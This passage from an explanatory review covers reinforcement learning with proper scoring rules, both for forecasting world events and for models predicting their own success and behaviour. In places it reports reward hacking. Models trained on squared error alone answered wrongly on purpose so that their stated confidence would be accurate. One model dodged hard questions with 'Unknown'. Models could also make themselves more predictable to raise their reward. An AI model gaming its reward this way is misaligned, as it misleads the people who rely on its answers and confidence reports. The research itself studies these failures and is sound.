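Most elections and product launches happen only once, so they have no win rate as a recurring football situation does. For such events, a prediction market's price can serve as a less noisy target than the outcome, and Levy used these prices in his thesis. In the later post, he reports that the model improved quickly on questions with busy markets, but that the improvement carried over poorly to other questions. He suspects that the model learned to look for forecasts other people had published, which are hard to find for questions that few people have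 discussed.

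## Training models to forecast world events

News archives and prediction markets hold many thousands of one-off events with known results, and each can serve as a training example. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration will announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before March 1, 2026. The model reads news published up to January 15, reasons in writing and states a probability. A separate program finds the result in later articles, and a scoring rule computes the reward from the probability and the result.

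Researchers can train a model to forecast events that have already happened, as long as the events are more recent than the text the model was trained on. This way, they don't have to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains a model on questions whose outcomes aren't known yet, and uses the negative squared error as the reward once they are. Over eight days of training, the model's accuracy on 500 questions generally improved.

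A model that forecasts tariffs can't change them, and it doesn't choose the answer whose probability it states. Squared error alone is therefore a safe reward for forecasting yes-or-no events. When models also had to answer a question, the same reward led them to give wrong answers deliberately.

### How the outcome can leak

A forecaster's honest probability depends on what it knows. If the text the model reads reveals the outcome, the best report is 0% or 100%, and training teaches the model to look for clues that won't exist when it forecasts future events. Leaks in the test questions also make the model look better at forecasting than it is.

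A model may remember an event rather than forecast it. To prevent this, researchers use events later than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, but developers don't always publish that date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, note that the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff and give inconsistent dates when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. *Future-as-Label* trained a Qwen3 model on forecasts dated from July 2024, so its claim that the model had never seen the outcomes depends on an uncertain cutoff. Ye and colleagues took a safer approach with AlphaBet, using only events that happened after the model's public release.

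Search engines are another source of leaks, even when they filter by date. Publishers update old articles, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of something that happened later. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of online search, and showed the model nothing published in the month before a question's resolution date. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues used a search service but removed test questions when another language model judged that their headlines revealed too much.

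Forecasting questions written from news articles can contain their own answers. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write such questions and another select the best, and more than 40% of the selected questions included the answer word for word. Rewriting or rejecting questions eliminated about 90% of these leaks, and a text search caught the rest. Training a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training improved the forecasts once the leaks were removed, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

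Collecting only questions that have already been settled causes a subtler leak. Suppose someone gathers questions in June of the form "Will this happen before December?" The only ones already settled are those where the event has happened, so their answer is always yes. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their test set by requiring that the original closing date had passed. They describe this precaution only for the test set, so the training questions may still have biased the model slightly towards yes.

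Newspapers also report some events late, so an article from before the supposed date of an event can reveal the result. Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date for each test question, but they skipped this costly step for the training data.

### From market questions to generated ones

Early work used outcomes to choose examples for a model to imitate. According to *Future-as-Label*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) sampled several forecasts with their reasoning and trained a model on those with good Brier scores. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) also used outcomes to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model. With fewer than 10,000 examples, they raised its accuracy by 7–10% and brought it level with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

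Turtel and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with the Brier reward on 10,000 Polymarket questions. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 program-generated questions. They tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions and counted any response without a readable probability as a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
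| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price at the same moment | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward. A model trained with it on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199 without combining forecasts. Adding more data and combining seven forecasts lowered the score to 0.190, but the figures don't separate the two effects. Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

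A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still use information that the price doesn't reflect. To check this, Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share per question, at the quoted price plus one cent, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The trained model's bets earned $52 over the whole test set, or about four cents each, and o1's bets earned $39. The simulation assumes that someone would have sold at the last quoted price, which may be doubtful in markets with little trading.

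In *Future-as-Label* (January 2026), Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions generated from news published before each forecast date, instead of on market questions. They used the log score as the reward but also reported Brier scores. A language model with access to later news decided each outcome without seeing the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but the forecaster could not exploit them. They tested the forecaster on 500 generated questions and, separately, on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

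| Forecaster | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained 32-billion-parameter model beat an untrained model seven times its size. But before training, the smaller model was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, so it had a lot of room for easy improvement.

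Chandak and colleagues wanted open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. Poor reasoning seldom leads to the right name, so it earns rewards less often than on yes-or-no questions. They generated 744,963 questions from 248,321 articles and kept 52,183. They added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus because training on open-ended questions alone hadn't improved the model's yes-or-no forecasts.

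Here the model chooses its answer, and under the RLCR reward it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero on about 40% of the questions. RLCR gives little reward for honest guesses on hard questions, so Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer. An honest guess with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p + p² instead of p², or 0.11 instead of 0.01 when p is 10%. The best confidence to state is still p, since the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. With this change, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and the confidence scores were as good as before.

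They tested the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster8B, on 302 open-ended questions about events between May and August 2025. It had a better combined score for accuracy and confidence than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters, though some larger models gave more correct answers. Its calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting.

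The forecasting company Mantic started from a stronger system. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, describes how Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with a Brier reward. Research agents had already gathered the evidence for each question. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might occur, and a tool converted these into a probability. The test used Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 and a rescaled log score:

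score = 100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right outcome scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research and tools, training added only 3 points, and the model's score stayed below 38.6, the full system's score before training.

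However, answers to the test questions could have leaked into the training data. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some came after the test questions, and the evidence gathered for them could mention how earlier events had turned out. The leak may well be small, because the training rewards forecasts and doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce what it reads. Turtel and colleagues ruled out this kind of leak by testing only on forecasts made after the last training question had been settled.

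The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models. Mantic found that the best combination of five forecasts was two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Five proper rules in one experiment

Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suspected that the Brier score's bounded reward made the updates less noisy. *Future-as-Label* had trained successfully with the log score. Neither project compared the two rules under controlled conditions, so *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* set out to do that. Its authors include Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project and Ville Satopää, a statistician who had worked with him on methods for analysing forecast errors.

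Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. The training set had 7,076 questions on subjects from geopolitics to sport, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome. Each run took 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one full pass through the data, with eight forecasts per question. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation or penalizing departures from the starting model.

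Three of the rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two come from the beta family, in which the weight given to users who act at a threshold t is proportional to

t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1)

When α and β are both 1, all thresholds get equal weight and the rule is the Brier score multiplied by a constant. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%. Beta(8,8) puts over 95% of its weight between 25% and 75%, so forecasts of 5% and 15% get nearly the same score.

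The test set had 965 questions, with five forecasts for each. The last row of the table follows from its base rate of 28.5%.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
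| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| None (always 28.5%) | 0.204 | −0.598 | 0 | 0.5 | |

Training with the Brier reward improved the model's Brier score by 0.0213, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.031. Its skill relative to the constant forecast rose from 9% to 19%. Someone who knew only the training set's base rate of 27% could have made practically the same constant forecast, so this baseline doesn't depend on hindsight.

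The differences between the rules are much smaller. The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worst on nearly every measure, as one might expect, since most of the events are unlikely and the rule gives little weight to small probabilities. The models trained with the Brier and log rules differ by only 0.0005 in Brier score. The order of the others also depends on how forecasts are counted. With a single forecast per question, the Beta(2,8) model has the best Brier score, at 0.1653, and the log-trained model falls to fourth of the five.

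### Bias, information and noise

Two models with nearly equal Brier scores can make different kinds of error. In 2021, Satopää and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish these errors by estimating bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the variation between forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to them. The method estimates all three from the forecasts and outcomes using a statistical model with normally distributed hidden variables, so the results depend on how well that model fits.

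The next table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
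| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Lower bias was the largest gain under every scoring rule except Beta(8,8), where information contributed about as much. All the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suits questions whose answer is usually no. Much of what they learned was therefore to lower their probabilities overall, which takes much less skill than telling likely events from unlikely ones.

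The Brier-trained model seems to have gained more information, and the log-trained model seems to have become more consistent. This difference could matter in practice, because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model improved to 0.1610 and the log-trained model to 0.1627. The untrained model improved more than either, from 0.1867 with one forecast to 0.1788.

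A single training run can't show whether such differences come from the scoring rule or from chance, because the same settings produce a different model with each random seed. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier training with three seeds each.

| Training run | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, three runs | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | −0.510, −0.510, −0.518 | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.743, 0.740, 0.735 |
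| Log, average | 0.1651 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.740 |
| Brier, three runs | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | −0.526, −0.527, −0.520 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.733, 0.733, 0.752 |
| Brier, average | 0.1662 | −0.524 | 0.066 | 0.740 |

The Brier model's small lead on the Brier score became a small deficit, and its lead in AUROC disappeared. On the Brier score, runs with the same reward differ by up to 0.005, while the two averages differ by 0.001, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either rule on that measure. The log reward's better calibration looks more reliable, but the gap is only about twice its standard error, and one of the three log runs was no better calibrated than the Brier runs. All three log runs had a better log score than all three Brier runs. If the rule made no difference, chance alone would separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

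The models' errors differed in the same way when the training was repeated, with more information in the Brier-trained models and less noise and bias in the log-trained ones. The statistical model gives each of these differences a probability above 99.9%, which is very high for only three runs per scoring rule.

Another possible explanation for the extra information is that the Brier-trained model reasoned about the articles for longer, writing 2.4 times as many tokens as the log-trained one. Longer reasoning isn't enough by itself, since the Beta(8,8) model wrote the most and forecast the worst. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the runs used unequal amounts of computation. They also used the same learning rate for every run, so a rule that did badly might have done better with settings tuned for it.

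### An agent that searches before it forecasts

In all these experiments, someone else had collected the evidence, but Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet to find its own. The model writes search queries, reads the articles it chooses and can run short programs for calculations, then divides its probability among the possible outcomes. It can retrieve only news articles published by the forecast date.

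They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events with the negative Brier score as the main reward. Most events appeared at several forecast dates, which gave 3,965 training tasks. They tested the model on 230 events from March to May 2026, again at several dates, and in a second test on 343 questions from the FutureX benchmark. The Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score, FutureX |
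|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 42.8% | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training lowered AlphaBet's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model. The betting crowd still forecast much better: its prices gave the actual outcome, by geometric mean, about 1.5 times the probability that AlphaBet did. Training with OpenForecaster's method made the score worse on the main test. Ye and colleagues think this is because the model learned from articles that had already been selected for it. When run as an agent, that model averaged 8.3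 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on a single date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than 14 days away and by 0.017 when it was within three days. Both models trained on the same outcomes, but the one trained on several dates saw almost four times as many different prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether it learned from changes in the evidence or just from the greater variety of prompts.

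Ye and colleagues also let the agent carry notes from one date to the next, but this didn't help, and the score was 0.630. Each forecast earned its own reward, so nothing rewarded the agent for writing notes that would be useful later.

An agent of this kind can fail by missing evidence or by misjudging the evidence it has. For a yes-or-no event, let c be the probability justified by everything published by the forecast date, h the probability justified by what the agent found, and q its report. If no outcomes leak, its expected squared error exceeds that of an ideal forecaster by the average of

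(c − h)² + (h − q)²

The Brier reward penalises both gaps, but it doesn't show which one training has closed. To find out, Ye and colleagues collected the articles the agent had found before and after training and gave them to several models that couldn't search.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
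| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles AlphaBet found after training, so AlphaBet had learned to find evidence that was useful to other models. With the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the improvement therefore came from better probabilities and one fifth from better evidence. AlphaBet was also 0.035 better with no articles, which suggests that it had also learned more sensible default probabilities.

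Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller search agent with a Brier reward on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. They report that it scored 0.254 on 265 questions, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. That is far too few questions to establish a lead of 0.002. If these scores are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both models.

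### How AI forecasters compare with people

Metaculus regularly sets a team of its ten best forecasting bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals won clearly in the second quarter of 2025, by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the teams may be equal or either may have a moderate lead.

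The best individual forecasters in that competition were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, even though some bots in such a large field had a good chance of scoring well by luck. The professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI system came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On August 20, a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, AI systems finished first and second, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins, as it did in Aldous's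 simulated tournaments. The repeated appearance of AI systems near the top is therefore better evidence of skill than the win.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI systems probably now forecast as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. The company says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small.

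None of these results shows the effect of a Brier reward. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the leading AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, which use additional software to organise a language model's research and forecasting. Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with off-the-shelf models, before it had trained any model to forecast.

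## Training models to predict their own success and behaviour

A model that predicts its own success or behaviour also produces the thing it is predicting, unlike a model that forecasts world events. Researchers have trained models to predict whether they will succeed at a whole task, what score their response will get, and how they would behave if given a particular prompt.

### Whether a task will succeed

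Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. A supervisor could use this number to decide whether to let the agent continue, check its work or take over. In a long task, many routes can lead to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right. Hathidara therefore scores the prediction at every step against the final outcome, which is clear.

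If the agent states a confidence of q, the reward for that step is 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent maximizes its expected reward by stating the chance of success given everything that has happened so far, and the added 1 doesn't change this.

The first experiment used recorded attempts by an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). In training, the model read the beginning of an attempt and wrote an action and a confidence, but it never carried out the action. The AUROC here compares steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones.

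| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after | AUROC of step number and output length alone | AUROC after, with step number and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained model. A high step number is a sign of failure because failed attempts last longer. In Hathidara's later ALFWorld runs, 20.1% of attempts succeeded but only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, so failed attempts were about four times as long on average. The last column shows that the trained model's confidence still contained some information about the outcome after Hathidara removed what step number and length could explain, while the untrained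 model's confidence contained almost none.

Hathidara also compared six forms of the confidence reward on WebShop. Three were strictly proper scores (Brier, log and spherical), and one was the absolute error, which is not strictly proper. The other two rewarded the model for putting steps in the right order and for supporting good decisions. All six gave an AUROC between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error, and the absolute error gave 0.839. Training without a confidence reward gave 0.559.

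AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so this result doesn't show that properness is unnecessary. Even pushing nearly every report to an extreme, as GRPO's division did in Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic experiment, damages the ranking only moderately. To test whether a proper rule leads to more honest reports, researchers have to compare ECE or Brier scores.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld, with six per task. The training rewarded both success and accurate confidence, and it didn't divide by the standard deviation. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence reward and a control that rewarded only the right format.

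| Training | Attempts that succeeded | AUROC, first three steps | ECE | Brier score | Success among the most confident 10% of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 0.250 | 49% |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.253 | 47% |
| Brier, with a bonus for middling confidence | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 0.052 | 56% |
| The same, with successes and failures weighted equally | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 61% |
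| Brier, with a bonus for varied confidence | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 64% |
| The same, with successes and failures weighted equally | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 66% |

Most of the fall in ECE and Brier score came from learning the base rate. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of about 0.054. The best version scored 0.044, about 18% lower, and two of the others did little or no better than the constant prediction.

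None of the four rewards was strictly proper, because each included a bonus that depended on the stated confidence. The first bonus was 0.4q(1 − q), which Hathidara added to keep the confidence away from 0% and 100%. With it, the best report for a chance of p is

q = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

An agent with no chance of success should then state 14%. The two versions with this bonus ended with an ECE of about 0.11. The other bonus rewarded distance from the group's average confidence, which exaggerates differences but doesn't shift the average. The two versions with that bonus had an ECE of about 0.05.

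The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. In one check before training, it gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first-step confidence had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. But it did not get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A supervisor could therefore use its confidence to decide which tasks to reassign, but not to notice when an attempt has started to go wrong. In TextWorld, training did improve comparisons between attempts at the same task by 0.07 in AUROC during the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt.

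### What score a response will get

Many requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no single right answer, so developers often have another language model, called a judge, score the responses. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the scores a judge would give its responses. After each answer, the model predicted five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward combined the judge's scores for the first three with the accuracy of all five predictions.

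The accuracy part is not a Brier score. It is

(1 − average absolute error / 9)^γ

where γ is greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues chose this exponent to put more pressure on large errors and stop the model from always predicting middling scores. It does discourage middling predictions, but by making exact hits more valuable. Suppose γ is 2 and the judge is equally likely to give 3 or 7 for a quality. Predicting 5 earns 0.60, while predicting 3 earns 0.65 on average. Under squared error, 5 would be the better prediction. A model trained with this reward should therefore state the score it thinks most likely in such a case, even if the average score would be quite different.

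Zhang and colleagues alternated this reinforcement learning with a second kind of training, in which the model learned to copy the judge's actual scores. This second kind adjusted only the model's predictions, not its answers. The team used 160 different examples, while the version of RLCR they adapted as a comparison used about 31 times as many. The table gives the accuracy formula's value on three sets of requests. A value of 1 would be perfect.

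| Requests | Before training | Adapted RLCR | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |

The model could already predict the judge fairly well from a few examples in its prompt, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the training brought out an existing ability. The gains persisted with judges not used in training, which suggests that the model did not just learn one judge's preferences.

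*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* describes a related method for problems with known answers. The model predicts how often it will solve a problem, how long its solution will be and which concepts it will use, and it earns a reward when these predictions are right. The paper reports that these predictions can also improve the model's problem-solving.

### How the model would behave

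In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. They determined the right answers by running the same model on the prompts in question, usually several times.

| Question to the model | Form of the answer | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|
| Would this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no | 0.50 |
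| What would you write in full? | Text | 1 |
| How likely is this edit to change your output? | Probability | 0.25 |
| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability | 0.25 |
| How confident were you in your answer? | Probability | 0.25 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice | 0.67 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your output most? | Choice | 0.67 |
| What edit would change your answer? | Text | 1 |
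| How likely is your output to have a certain feature? | Probability | 0.25 |

For a stated probability q and a measured frequency f, the score is 1 − (q − f)². In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict the probability that its code for a programming problem would call at least one built-in function from a list. It stated 0.92, expecting to use the function "max", but only one of five sampled programs called a listed function. The frequency was 0.20, so the score was 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. Five samples measure the true rate only roughly, so if that rate is 50%, a model that states exactly 50% still loses 0.05 on average.

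Even strong models made simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. When Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, but both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake with a puzzle whose prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored this instruction in all five samples, but picked it as the part of the prompt that affected its answer most.

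A high score can reflect predictable behaviour more than self-knowledge. If edits change a model's answers only 5% of the time, always answering "no" to the first question scores 0.95. Zeng and colleagues therefore define skill as the model's score minus that of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer or the average frequency. Unlike the Brier skill score, this measure does not divide the difference by the reference score, so its maximum depends on how well the simple rule does. For a yes-or-no question, the most common answer is right at least half the time, so skill can be at most 0.50. For a probability, the average frequency scores at least 0.75, so skill can be at most 0.25.

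The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 1, but the maxima in the table average only about 0.54. The models still have a lot of room to improve, though less than a ceiling of 1 would imply.

To build the training data, Zeng and colleagues took questions from about a hundred datasets and had another language model propose edits. They ran the model they were training on both versions of each prompt to see whether its answer changed. The reward was the same score as in the test, plus 0.5 for a readable response. Training on a mixture of the tasks improved the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on four datasets held out of training. It also improved smaller and larger Qwen3 models.

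Llama often improved on tasks other than the one it had trained on, though unevenly. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on long conversations in which an agent might show behaviours such as self-preservation. The model had to predict what score a judge would give its behaviour after an edit to the conversation. This training improved Llama and GPT-OSS on the ordinary test questions but made Qwen3-8B worse. Training by imitating the right answers, without reinforcement learning, did not transfer reliably.

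### Does better self-prediction require introspection?

The reward depends only on how accurate the prediction is, however the model arrives at it. A model might use special access to its own workings, but it might also use clues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by training two models to predict the behaviour of one of them. They asked questions such as what the second character of a response would be, and the models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More training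 data did not close the gap.

Two further results suggest that the models used information about themselves. Their training examples contained only the most likely behaviour for each prompt, yet their predictions also reflected how often they behaved in other ways. On one task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour, the gap was 21.3 points. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Without new training in self-prediction, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

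Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In their tests, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself did, although self-prediction did have an advantage on one task when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that the predictor's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

The difference may come from the questions. The second character of a response is an arbitrary detail that varies between models, but whether a misleading statement will change an answer depends partly on how hard the question is, which another model can judge. Consistent with this, Binder and colleagues' trained models could not reliably predict whether their answers would be correct or whether a biased prompt would sway them, which are questions much like Zeng and colleagues'. The models also failed to predict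 features of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character. Models therefore seem to have some special access to short, simple facts about their next response, but the gains on Zeng and colleagues' benchmark don't require it.

### Becoming easier to predict

A model can also improve its predictions by changing its behaviour. Suppose a model uses a loop in half of its programs, and the reward compares its predicted probability of using a loop with what it does in a single program. Always or never using loops would cut the expected penalty for an honest prediction from 0.25 to zero. The RLCR reward favours success over failure, but nothing favours one neutral habit over another, such as using loops over avoiding them.

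Comparing the prediction with a frequency weakens this incentive, because a frequency is less noisy than a single outcome. With five samples, a model could gain at most 0.05 by becoming completely predictable.

Whether training acts on the incentive to change behaviour depends on which tokens it adjusts. In Zeng and colleagues' training, the rewarded response usually contained only the prediction, and the behaviour came from separate samples. They also measured most of the behaviour once, before training began, so a later change in behaviour would not have raised the reward. The exception was the task of writing an edit that changes the model's answer, because the program tested each edit during training. A model whose answers became easier to change would score better on this task, but training still adjusted only the text of the edit.

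If the behaviour is measured only once, the labels can become outdated. If the model used loops 40% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the reward would still favour a prediction of 40%. That prediction would be 20 percentage points off the model's current behaviour, which would add 0.04 to the expected penalty. Zeng and colleagues tested a version that regularly remeasured the behaviour and found no significant difference in performance. This suggests their fairly small updates hardly changed the behaviour, but longer training might change it more.

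A developer could reintroduce the incentive to be predictable by training several versions of a model and keeping the one that predicts itself best. This selection would favour the most predictable version, even if no single training run rewarded predictability.

Binder and colleagues found that their models' behaviour became less varied after training. They reweighted the test questions to remove this effect, and GPT-4o still predicted its changed behaviour better than its old behaviour, by 36.3% to 21.3%. The models learned from fixed examples and were not rewarded for being predictable, so the loss of variety was a side effect. A rise in self-prediction accuracy still needs this kind of correction, because less varied behaviour is easier to predict.

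The incentive is much stronger when the prediction and the behaviour are part of the same rewarded response. The best evidence is that models trained on the squared error alone gave deliberately wrong answers. Hathidara's agents could have done something similar by failing every task and stating 0%, but their training also rewarded success, and the confidence reward had a weight of 1, the largest safe value. Their success rate stayed at 19–20%.

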